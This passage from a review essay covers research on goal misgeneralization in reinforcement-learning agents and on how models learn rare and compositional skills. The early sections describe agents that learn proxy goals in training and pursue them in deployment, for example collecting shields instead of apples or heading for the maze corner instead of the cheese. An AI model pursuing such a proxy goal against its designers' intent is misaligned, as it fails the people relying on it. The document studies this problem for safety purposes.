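Shah and colleagues produced a similar fault by varying the length of a game. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple, loses a point when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples.

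Training did contain the information that separates the goals, because it had rewarded the agent for apples and never for shields. But pursuing the wrong goal had reduced the agent's reward only a little. Agents trained on 100-step episodes met stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The agent with short training took more shields than the well-trained agents did, but fewer than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

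### When the wrong goal is good enough

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how rarely a wrong goal must conflict with the intended one for ordinary training to tolerate it. They treat a goal as a reward function and an environment as a collection of levels, such as mazes with different layouts. A policy's return in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less. They scale returns to between 0 and 1.

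A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. A share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

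Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. They prove in Theorem 1 that if α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, where its return on the intended goal is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs such a policy, which does what is best for the proxy goal in every level. In each distinguishing level, it does so in a way that costs more than C.

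1. In non-distinguishing training levels, the policy earns the full intended return, by the definition of those levels.
2. In distinguishing training levels, it earns at least 0, where the best policy earns at most 1. These levels make up a share α of training, so its average falls short by at most α.
3. Since α ≤ ε, that shortfall is within what training tolerates.
4. In deployment, the policy loses more than C in a share β of levels and nothing in the rest, so its average falls short by more than βC.

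Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and a policy passes training if its average return is within 0.02 of the best. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, half the allowed shortfall. Now suppose 99% of deployment levels are distinguishing, and following the proxy lowers the return by more than 0.8 in each. The same policy's average return is then more than 0.79 below the best, out of a possible 1.

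The tolerance ε is whatever gap remains when engineers stop training, not a setting they choose. The average also doesn't show how a policy's failures are distributed across levels. A policy that fails one level in a hundred at random has the same average as one that runs to the wrong place in every distinguishing level, but only the second fails almost everywhere in deployment.

An α above ε does not guarantee safety. The policy in the proof loses more than αC in training, so training is certain to reject it only once αC reaches ε. In the example, that happens when 2.5% of levels are distinguishing. Even then, a policy that follows the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels could be acceptable.

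If α is zero, better optimization cannot rule out the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a lemma for this case, in which two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but different best policies in some other situation. If training could produce any robustly capable agent that does well by the intended goal on the training situations, then it could produce one that pursues the other goal. If α is above zero, a small enough ε rules out that proxy.

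The claim that a model's goal stays undetermined at any practical scale also requires that there be many proxy goals, each exposed only by its own rare situations, so that better training keeps ruling some out while others remain. Theorem 1 concerns one proxy at a time, so it doesn't establish this. Training may also rule out several proxies at once. For example, a single maze with the cheese in the middle separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner", "go up and left" and "go where two walls meet". The pessimistic view depends heavily on how long the tail of proxies is for a realistic task, which is unknown.

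### How rare is too rare in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the ordinary training method, domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix. They used three grid worlds, each a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls, and varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

| World | What earns reward | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share at which ordinary training mostly stopped misgeneralizing |
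|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, each of which uses up a key | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, rather than 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents did badly on distinguishing levels. They still did well on ordinary levels and scored well by the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, which rules out general incompetence. The thresholds differ from one another and from the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun, so there is no reason to expect a universal figure.

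The agents met many distinguishing levels even when the percentage was small. With the published settings, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million levels, so an α of 1% means about 16,000 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse still misgeneralized after training with about 16,000 levels that had the cheese outside the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, about 16,000 distinguishing levels were enough to prevent this.

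Longer training partly made up for rarity. In Cheese on a Dish with an α of 0.1%, the fault was present after 200 million steps but gradually disappeared as training approached 1.5 billion, by which time the mouse had met about 12,000 distinguishing levels. At lower values of α, 1.5 billion steps were not enough. This looks much like the quantization model's threshold τ, which here would be perhaps several thousand examples. That estimate is rough because the longer experiment had only three runs per setting.

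### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose changing what training optimizes. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best achievable return there minus the return the policy gets. Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Training for *minimax expected regret* instead means finding the policy with the smallest average regret on whatever mix of levels is worst for it. If a policy runs to the corner, its worst mix consists of levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare those levels were originally.

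They prove (Theorem 2) that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the deployment mix, whatever the share α. In the example above, its shortfall would be at most 0.02, compared with more than 0.79 for the proxy-follower.

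The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The trainer must be able to produce distinguishing levels, but need not know in advance which levels they are or what the proxy is. The reward in those levels must be correct, and the deployment levels must lie within the space that training can search. A maze simulator meets all of these conditions. To meet them, a company training a scheduling assistant in 2019 would have had to simulate a lockdown and score the assistant's behaviour in it correctly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. The guarantee also weakens when the policy can observe only part of its level, because some regret is then unavoidable.

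Searching for levels with high regret works better here than searching for levels with the lowest return. When the researchers searched for low return in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels for most training mixes were mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. No policy can score in such a maze, so the mouse learned little and did badly even on ordinary levels. A search for high regret discards these mazes because their regret is zero.

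No practical method can search every mix of levels, so the experiments used two approximations. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) draws levels from the ordinary mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores the levels with the highest regret for further training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL therefore had to draw a distinguishing level by chance before it could make variants of it.

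Both methods usually raised the share of distinguishing levels in training well above α, and agents then learned the intended goal in many cases where ordinary training failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at an α of 1%, and some succeeded at lower values. The best results came from ACCEL when it was given the exact maximum return for each level, which the researchers computed with a maze-solving algorithm. This combination was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

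The practical versions have no such algorithm and must estimate the best possible return, for instance by using the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return in a level with only three chests, so ACCEL underestimated both the best possible return there and the regret, and filled its store with the wrong levels. PLR suffered less from this bias because the estimate had less influence on which levels it could choose.

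Other researchers are still working on this weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that computing exact regret is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) aims for better estimates. It also describes a guarantee that holds only if the agent and the level-picking program reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

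Each regret-based method in the main experiments also failed when α was below a certain value. When α was zero, there were no distinguishing levels to amplify. ACCEL could still prevent the fault, but only in a version whose edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Whoever designed those edits had to think of making the cheese movable, but did not have to know that the corner was a proxy.

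Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable level-picking program should be better at finding or inventing rare situations with high regret. This seems right for situations that a simulator can produce and a reward function can score, but a better search would not correct a reward function that is wrong in the situations the search finds.

### From possible to likely

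Theorem 1 proves that an acceptable policy with the wrong goal exists. The policy with the intended goal is also acceptable, and scores better whenever α is above zero. Which of the two training finds depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and training method to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit about equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor proxies when they are simpler or give more frequent feedback. For example, an agent finds keys before it can open chests.

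The strongest evidence that bias matters comes from an experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues on Cheese on a Dish. Their agents receive each maze as a stack of grids, each showing one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn about. When only one grid showed the dish, even ordinary training at small values of α mostly taught the mouse to go to the cheese, though distinguishing levels were just as rare as before.

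This weakens any argument that rarity alone leads to wrong goals. When situations are rare, the model's inductive bias determines which goal it learns, and that may well be the intended one. In this world, the researchers had deliberately built in the bias.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of when the bias should favour a simple policy with higher regret. They analyse an idealized learner that, after n episodes, prefers the policy with the lowest value of

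n·G + λ·log n

where G is the policy's average regret and λ measures its complexity, roughly how precisely training has to set the parameters to get that behaviour. Early on, a low λ can outweigh a high G. A more complex policy with lower regret takes over when n/log n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in G.

If a proxy policy and the intended policy differ only in distinguishing levels, their difference in average regret is α times the typical loss in those levels. The number of episodes needed to switch from the proxy to the intended policy therefore grows slightly faster than 1/α. If the difference in λ is 30 and the proxy loses half the available return in each distinguishing level, the switch comes after about 67,000 episodes when α is 1%, and about 820,000 when it is 0.1%. The quantization model has nearly the same rule for rare skills, which need data in proportion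 to 1/p.

Elliott and colleagues tested the general pattern in a simplified Cheese in the Corner with no inner walls. As predicted, regret fell in sudden steps while the estimated complexity rose. Agents at first moved up or left with equal probability, and could end up heading directly for the cheese. It is still unclear how closely real training follows the idealized learner. The theory also gives no reason to expect a wrong goal when the intended policy is as simple as the proxy, which fits the result with a single dish grid.

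Predicting which proxy a network will prefer is harder. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. If the image-processing networks in these two studies had different preferences even in simple mazes, guessing the preferences of a much larger system from first principles looks hopeless.

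Brown and Young's work is more encouraging about predicting preferences from data. They tested agents on 276 pairs of objects, and also gave some agents a second stage of training on a different object. Values from the first stage persisted into the second, and agents that already valued one feature were slower to value new ones. A model with 57 adjustable constants, fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, predicted many of their preferences from their training histories alone. It worked even on two-stage histories when fitted only to single-stage ones. However, each agent had only one training run, and all shared one network design.

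All of this evidence comes from small networks in games, usually with a proxy that the researchers had planted. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) found only demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, some with crude differences between training and test, and no case of real-world harm. These are serious limitations, though not every proxy was planted. Shah and colleagues studied an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following and losing points, even though it could observe the losses. The researchers designed this test, but the proxy of following the partner had arisen without their planting it.

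### Whether "goal" is the right word

Hadshar also doubts that these experiments show systems learning goals at all, since researchers observe only behaviour and infer the goals. A wrong goal can be hard to tell from incompetence. Hadshar's example is a network that learned to call skin tumours malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, which could be described as competent at finding rulers or incompetent at diagnosing cancer. Hadshar argues that systems with faults this visible are unlikely to reach deployment. But testers would notice this fault only if they used photographs of malignant tumours without rulers or benign tumours with them.

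Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test for whether an agent is seeking a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were seeking some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for an agent that headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

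The word "goal" describes their CoinRun agent only loosely, because no single goal fitted both of its parts. One part chose actions and the other estimated how much reward lay ahead. The estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Its actions fitted the goal "go right", while its estimates fitted "reach the wall".

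Brown and Young think the useful question is whether describing agents as having preferences predicts anything. They gave each object a single score for each agent. For 89.7% of the pairs of objects held back from the fitting, those scores correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Training did not require the agents to be that consistent.

How much an agent's goal helps explain its behavior depends on the setting. In Elliott and colleagues' open grid, an agent can reach the corner just by moving up or left at every step, so calling the corner its goal explains nothing further. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' walled mazes, an agent with the same habit would often get stuck. Their agents found routes to the corner through mazes they had never seen, and someone who knew only their goal could have predicted that they would.

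## The view that larger models reach rare cases through shared structure

Many rare situations are unusual mixtures of familiar things, like the nut-free, step-free table for fourteen at ten at night. On one view, larger models handle these situations through *shared structure*, meaning rules or components learned from common cases that also determine the right answer in rare ones. The case for lasting brittleness rests on the opposite assumption, that a network has to learn each rare situation separately.

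### Counting parts and combinations

Suppose a model must learn 1,000 skills and each input requires three of them. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 possible triples, or about 166 million. A model that needed a thousand examples of every triple would need at least 166 billion examples, but around a million might be enough if it could learn the skills separately and then combine them.

Nearly all triples of skills are rare, even when no single skill is. Suppose the skills follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1, and each input draws its three skills independently. The least common skill then appears in about one input in 2,500, while the three least common skills appear together in about one in 70 billion.

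A long tail of inputs can therefore come from a fairly short list of skills, and many rare situations may just be combinations of those skills. We can use this arithmetic to work out how much less a network would have to learn if it learned to combine skills, but not whether training produces such a network.

### A grammar with rare rules

The *Random Hierarchy Model* is an artificial language in which researchers can separate rare rules from rare combinations of rules. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart use it in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. Each production rule in the language's grammar replaces a symbol with a fixed number of symbols from the level below. A program starts from a label at the top and picks rules at random, level by level, until only visible tokens remain. No two symbols can produce the same group of symbols, so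 anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the label.

A toy grammar for customers' messages works in the same way:

- *complaint* becomes PRODUCT FAULT or FAULT PRODUCT
- *praise* becomes PRODUCT MERIT or MERIT PRODUCT
- PRODUCT becomes "the kettle" (99% of the time) or "this teapot" (1%)
- FAULT becomes "leaks badly" (99%) or "broke yesterday" (1%)
- MERIT becomes "pours well" or "looks lovely"

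One derivation from this grammar is:

```
              complaint
             /         \
        PRODUCT         FAULT
        /     \        /     \
     this   teapot  broke  yesterday
```

Only one complaint in 10,000 mentions both the teapot and the breakage. In a training set of 1,000 complaints, each of the two rare phrases appears about ten times, but there is a 90% chance that the two never appear together. A learner that has worked out the rules would still label a complaint containing both correctly, while one that memorizes whole messages would probably fail.

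"Leaks badly" and "broke yesterday" both occur in complaints and never in praise, because both come from the hidden symbol FAULT. In general, groups of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlation with the label. With enough examples, a network can detect these shared correlations and treat the groups as interchangeable. It then has one fewer level of the grammar to learn, and can repeat the process.

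The theory assumes that a network learns a rule once the rule's effect on these correlations stands out from sampling noise. For a grammar with L levels, v symbols per level and m equally common rules per symbol, this takes about v·m^L examples. A grammar with three levels, 25 symbols per level and 25 rules per symbol, where each rule produces a pair of symbols, can generate about 153 billion different inputs. A network should learn to classify all of them from roughly 390,000 examples.

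### What changes when some rules are rare

Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart then gave the rules at one level a Zipf distribution, so that a symbol's kth most common rule had a frequency f_k proportional to k^(−(1+a)). When the network must predict the label, learning that rule takes about v·m^(L−1)/f_k examples. This has the same form as the quantization model's τ/p_k, except that the threshold τ is replaced by v·m^(L−1), which is set by the hierarchy.

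After P examples, the classification error is approximately

ε(P) ≈ s^(L−1) · (P / (v·m^(L−1)))^(−a/(1+a))

where s is the number of symbols each rule produces. The final exponent is the same as that of Hutter's memorizing learner, although this network is working out a grammar. The hierarchy determines how long the first phase lasts, since the decline sets in only after about v·m^(L−1) examples. Deep networks that the researchers trained on the artificial data followed both predictions closely.

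In next-token prediction, by contrast, a network learns to use nearby clues before distant ones. Learning each further level of the grammar takes about m² times as much data and reduces the remaining avoidable loss by a factor of v^(s−1)/m. In one experiment, every rule produced a pair (s = 2), with 32 symbols per level (v = 32) and 8 rules per symbol (m = 8). Each level should then need 64 times the data and cut the remaining loss to a quarter, so loss should fall as P^(−1/3), where P is the amount of training data. The measured curves approached this slope whether the rules were equally common or one of them had all the probability. The Zipf distribution affected the details of the curve and the floor it approached, but not the exponent.

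The two tasks differ because their remaining errors have different causes. A label depends on the whole input, so one unrecognized phrase can make it wrong, and late in training the errors come from inputs that contain a rare rule. In next-token prediction, most of the avoidable loss comes from distant context that the network can't use yet. Rare rules are a smaller problem there, at least when each symbol has a fixed number of rules, and with eight per symbol the tail is short.

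Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart conclude that, in both tasks, a network needs more data to learn the rules behind rare features and cannot deduce them from more frequent rules. It can't work out what "broke yesterday" means from "leaks badly". But once it has learned both rare phrases from separate messages, it doesn't need an example that contains both.

The next-token result also undermines the forecasts based on the quantization model, which use the exponent of the loss curve to measure how heavy the tail of skills is. In this grammar, the exponent gives no information about the tail. A small exponent could mean that many rare skills are missing, or that long-range context is slow to learn.

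### From the artificial grammar to real text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, took this account of next-token prediction to real text. Their derivation has three steps:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β).
2. In a corpus of P tokens, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore make use of context up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)).
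3. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). Putting in the usable distance from step 2 gives an avoidable loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Both β and γ are properties of the text. For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185. The predicted exponent for a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.141. The loss curves of models trained from scratch matched both predictions over most of the range tested, and the researchers had not adjusted any constants to make them fit.

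This is better quantitative support than the quantization model has, because Michaud and colleagues could measure skill frequencies only roughly. Still, Cagnetta and colleagues needed trained models to estimate γ, and even their largest corpora let models use only a few tens of tokens of context. Current systems train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than a hundred thousand at a time, so it is unclear whether the same mechanism dominates in them.

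Nor does a match in average loss show that models handle rare inputs well. It removes one reason for thinking that they don't.

### Arora and Goyal's argument from the scaling law

Arora and Goyal (2023) make a more direct argument about combinations of skills in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They divide text into pieces that range from a paragraph to a few pages. In their model, an unknown process draws k skills at random and writes a piece that a reader can understand only by using all of them. In the simple version of the quantization model, each input needs a single skill.

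Their example is a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To work out who "they" are, a reader must resolve the pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun would require quite different knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood each piece of text. Its competence at a skill is its success rate on pieces that need that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on pieces that need all of them. Arora and Goyal assume that errors on the questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss. They also assume the scaling law holds, so they don't have to analyse training.

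Suppose the model makes mistakes on a share θ of the pieces. Nobody knows which pieces these are, so the proof allows for the worst possible arrangement. Because every piece is attached to k random skills, even the worst arrangement can't pile the errors onto a large share of the skills. At least 1 − u of the skills have an error rate of at most cθ whenever

k · θ · D(cu ‖ u) > H(θ)

Here H(θ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, and D(cu ‖ u) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a coin with probability cu differs from one with probability u. The right side reflects the number of ways to choose the pieces with errors, and the left side reflects how unlikely random links are to concentrate the errors that badly. If the model fails on 5% of pieces and each piece needs eight skills, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most about 17%.

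The result for combinations follows from treating each pair of skills as one skill. When the avoidable loss halves, the guarantee that held for individual skills holds for pairs, and after a second halving it holds for sets of four. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, each halving requires roughly ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at individual skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases in data, to 10 trillion tokens, the larger model should be about as good at most sets of eight skills as the smaller one was at individual skills. There are about 2.5 × 10^27 such sets, so even if every token introduced a new one, the training data would contain fewer than one in a hundred trillion of them.

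Much of this strong conclusion is already in the premises. New text consists mostly of new combinations, and under the scaling law, larger models predict new text better. Larger models must therefore be handling new combinations, though the theory doesn't explain how. The rate also depends on the disputed scaling exponent and would be far lower if the smaller estimates are right.

The guarantee is weakest for the rarest skills because the theorem weights skills by how often they occur. If each piece of text needs eight skills, a model that fails on only 5% of pieces could still fail completely on a group of skills that together make up about 0.6% of all uses, and that group could include a great many very rare skills. Arora and Goyal observe that combinations of frequent skills emerge sooner, that many skills and combinations may never be learned, and that the guarantee covers only text from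 the same distribution as the training data.

The assumption of random mixing also matters, because real skills tend to occur together. A text about tax law, for example, is much more likely to require arithmetic than knowledge of sea shanties. If errors are concentrated in the unlikely combinations, a model can have an excellent average score and still do poorly on exactly the combinations the theory was supposed to cover.

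### Why a larger network might prefer general rules

Arora and Goyal don't explain why a growing network should learn rules instead of storing more examples, but the writer Gwern suggests a reason in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that simple, uniform networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour as they grow, because that becomes the easiest way to do well on enough varied data.

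Gwern pictures a large network as containing a huge number of smaller candidate solutions. Those that memorize examples or rely on superficial cues learn fastest, so the network relies on them at first. But a solution that memorizes has to grow with the number of cases. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. By that estimate, memorizing takes less space than the general procedure for numbers below 100, which have 10,000 ordered pairs, but more for numbers below 1,000, which have a million. Once the data contain enough different sums, the simplest solution that predicts them is addition, which also works for sums that nobody has written down.

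There is some evidence that models memorize first and generalize later. Gwern points to video games such as CoinRun, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learn those levels individually, while agents trained on thousands begin to cope with new ones. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) reports the same pattern in networks that predict how actions change a small artificial world. In a world where some actions undo others, the networks had learned every transition in their training data after 1,200 steps, but needed about 16,000 to get half of the withheld transitions right.

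In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also argues that if, as critics often say, only real generalization and reasoning can solve the tail of situations in driving or language, then a model that does solve it must have learned to generalize and reason. Training keeps pushing models in this direction because once they have learned the easy predictions, they can improve only by learning the hard ones. A model that guesses randomly between "he" and "she" has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than one that always gets the pronoun right, but any human reader would notice the mistakes.

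That reply is conditional, so a pessimist can accept it and still deny that models will ever solve the tail. Gwern doesn't claim the argument is conclusive either. The essay lists several ways it could have failed. For instance, there might not be enough text in the world, or a network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning anything more abstract. Gwern answers that GPT-3 kept improving when many people had expected it to stall.

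A general rule saves a model capacity only if it replaces many memorized cases, so training should favour rules that have plenty of common instances. A model can solve a rare sum because the common sums make addition worth learning. This doesn't help with a rule that covers only a few unusual cases, and Gwern concedes that for rare problems there may be too few instances to do better than memorize the answer.

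### When one example settles many cases

In the quantization model, a network needs τ examples of each skill to learn it. In two other theories, a small amount of the right evidence can make many inferences possible at once.

Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, treat skills as points and link two of them when they appear together often enough in the training text. They assume that a model that can combine skill 1 with skill 2, and skill 2 with skill 3, can also combine 1 with 3. Whether a model can combine a set of skills then depends on whether a path of links connects them.

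If links form at random, random graph theory predicts that the skills will form small separate clusters while each skill has fewer than one link on average. Beyond that point, one giant cluster suddenly appears and quickly takes in most of the others. With 1,000 skills, 1,500 linked pairs (0.3% of all pairs) would put about 94% of the skills in the giant cluster. A model could then handle about 83% of the 166 million triples.

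This argument depends almost entirely on transitivity, which Nayak and Varshney assume rather than derive. Transitivity can fail, since many people can cook while talking and talk while driving but can't cook while driving. The links between skills also won't be random in practice. A rare skill has few chances to appear alongside others, so it is likely to join the giant cluster late, if at all.

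Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, asks when the facts in the training data determine an inference that the data don't contain. In Rydel's model, a network learns a position for every object and a displacement for every relation. If b lies one step "east" of a, then a's position plus the displacement for "east" should equal b's position. To follow two relations in a row, the network adds their displacements.

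Each training fact is then a linear equation. Those equations determine an untrained inference if and only if it can be built by adding and subtracting them. Otherwise, several arrangements of the objects fit all the training facts but give different answers for the inference, so more training on the same facts does not favor the right answer.

In one experiment, networks accurately learned the layouts of two separate grids of objects that used the same relations, but not where one grid lay relative to the other. On average, they correctly answered at most one of 80 questions about pairs of objects in different grids. Rydel then added one fact connecting an object in the first grid to an object in the second. After 30,000 more passes through the data, networks of different depths averaged between 78 and 80 correct answers. Identical networks that kept training without the added fact still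 averaged fewer than one.

One unusual example may therefore be more useful than a million ordinary ones if it settles something they leave open, and a model may need no examples of a rare case if the common cases already determine the answer. The benefit took time to appear, though, and most of the networks temporarily forgot at least one of the original facts while adjusting to the new one.

Rydel's networks were linear, and their worlds followed simple additive rules. The design also made the task much easier by representing every relation as a displacement that works the same way everywhere. A language model has to learn which relations behave like that.

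### Whether combining skills is itself a skill for common cases

The counting argument assumed that combining skills is a single further skill, and that the model had learned it. The main objection to the optimistic view is that models may learn to combine only the patterns that appeared in enough different settings during training. Rare combinations would then be as much of a problem as rare skills.

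Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) state the objection precisely in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. In their basic task, each input has three tokens. A random table maps the first two tokens to a hidden intermediate result, and a second random table maps that result and the third token to the answer. The network is trained only on the three tokens and the answer.

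Suppose that in the training data, the openings "A B" and "C D" give the same answer when the same third token follows. A learner can infer that the two openings are interchangeable. If it has seen "C D E", it can then answer "A B E" without having seen it. Chang and colleagues call this pattern matching, and they call the set of inputs a learner can reach through such substitutions its *coverage*. They measure the strength of the evidence that two openings are interchangeable by counting the shared settings in which both have given the same answer.

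With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to make every test input of familiar parts reachable from at least one shared setting, but the networks still failed on many of these inputs. They became reliable much sooner on inputs supported by more evidence, and needed around 20,000 examples, about a third of all the combinations available for training, to get nearly all of the inputs right. When a test input needed a table entry that had never been used in training, accuracy was no better than guessing.

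Chang and colleagues drew their examples uniformly, but they point out that real data are uneven. A rare combination may be within coverage but have too little evidence behind it for a model to handle it in practice.

Larger networks did not need less data. The number of examples required grew as n^2.26, where n is the number of possible tokens, and this exponent stayed the same as the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It falls within the theoretical range of 2 to 2.5. This is probably the hardest result in the literature to reconcile with the view that size alone produces better composition.

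The exponent is less discouraging. Doubling n produces eight times as many combinations and four times as many entries in each table, but it multiplies the data requirement by only about 4.8. The data requirement therefore grows slightly faster than the number of parts, and the networks need a smaller share of the combinations as n increases. Composition worked in these experiments, but it required each part to appear in several settings.

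Writing out the intermediate result, as language models do when they reason step by step, reduced the amount of data needed. In a three-step version of the task, it lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 over the sizes tested. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) represents this kind of reasoning as a search through a graph of learned skills, so that a model can spend more computation on a hard combination when it encounters one.

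Some tasks remained hard even with the steps written out. When the second token affected the answer both directly and through the intermediate result, networks trained for the usual time fell short even after seeing nearly every available combination. Many real tasks have this structure. For example, the date of a dinner affects both which restaurants are open and which guests can come.

The objection is probably weaker for most real skills than for the random tables, because Chang and colleagues deliberately removed every regularity except interchangeable parts. They name two other ways a network can generalize. It can learn a property of an operation that holds for all inputs, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, or it can reuse one operation at different points in a task. Addition has both kinds of regularity, which the random tables lack.

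Networks seem to use some available regularities and miss others, so the ability to combine what they have learned evidently isn't a single ability that a network either has or lacks. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, networks trained on pairs of actions applied the rule that one action undoes another to unseen cases with at least 93% accuracy. They never managed this for the rule that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when they trained on sequences long enough to contain the whole cycle.

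A part can also be common in the training data and still be hard to combine with other parts. In SCAN, a standard test in which networks translate simple commands into sequences of actions, the verb "jump" appears in the training set only as a one-word command, but the test uses it in longer commands. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) uses this test, and its title attributes the improvement to variety in the training data. Adding more copies of the one-word command would make "jump" more frequent without showing how it fits with other words.

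The optimistic view therefore requires examples of common parts in many different combinations, but not in every combination. It is hard to judge whether ordinary text provides them while nobody can list the parts. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes both Arora and Goyal's theory and the quantization model for leaving open what the parts are and how they combine in practice. Without such a list, a failure on a strange input could mean that the model lacks a skill, or that it has every skill the input needs but has never used two of them together.

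## Whether frequency alone decides what is learned first

In the quantization model, the order in which skills are learned depends only on how often each is used, and a skill used a tenth as often takes ten times as much training. The opposing view is that the order also depends on what the network already knows. A network that already has the components of a rare skill may learn it well before a common skill whose components it lacks.

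On both views, networks should learn rare things later on average, because they get fewer chances to learn them. A correlation between frequency and learning time therefore doesn't support one view over the other. The informative cases are equally common skills that networks learn at different times, and rarer skills that they learn before more common ones.

### Rare tokens come later

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs. Their models had between 290 million and 6 billion parameters, and trained on up to 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. For each token in a text held back from training, they fitted the loss with an S-shaped curve:

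loss at step s ≈ ℓ + Δ·[1 − σ(λ(s − t))]

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, ℓ is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, and λ is its steepness. The middle of the drop, t, is the token's learning time.

Many tokens were learned quickly and progressively fewer took longer, roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues combined these learning times with a single average shape for the drop in loss, and closely reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The method also worked when they varied the amount of data or model size instead of the number of steps. This agrees with the quantization model's account of smooth scaling curves.

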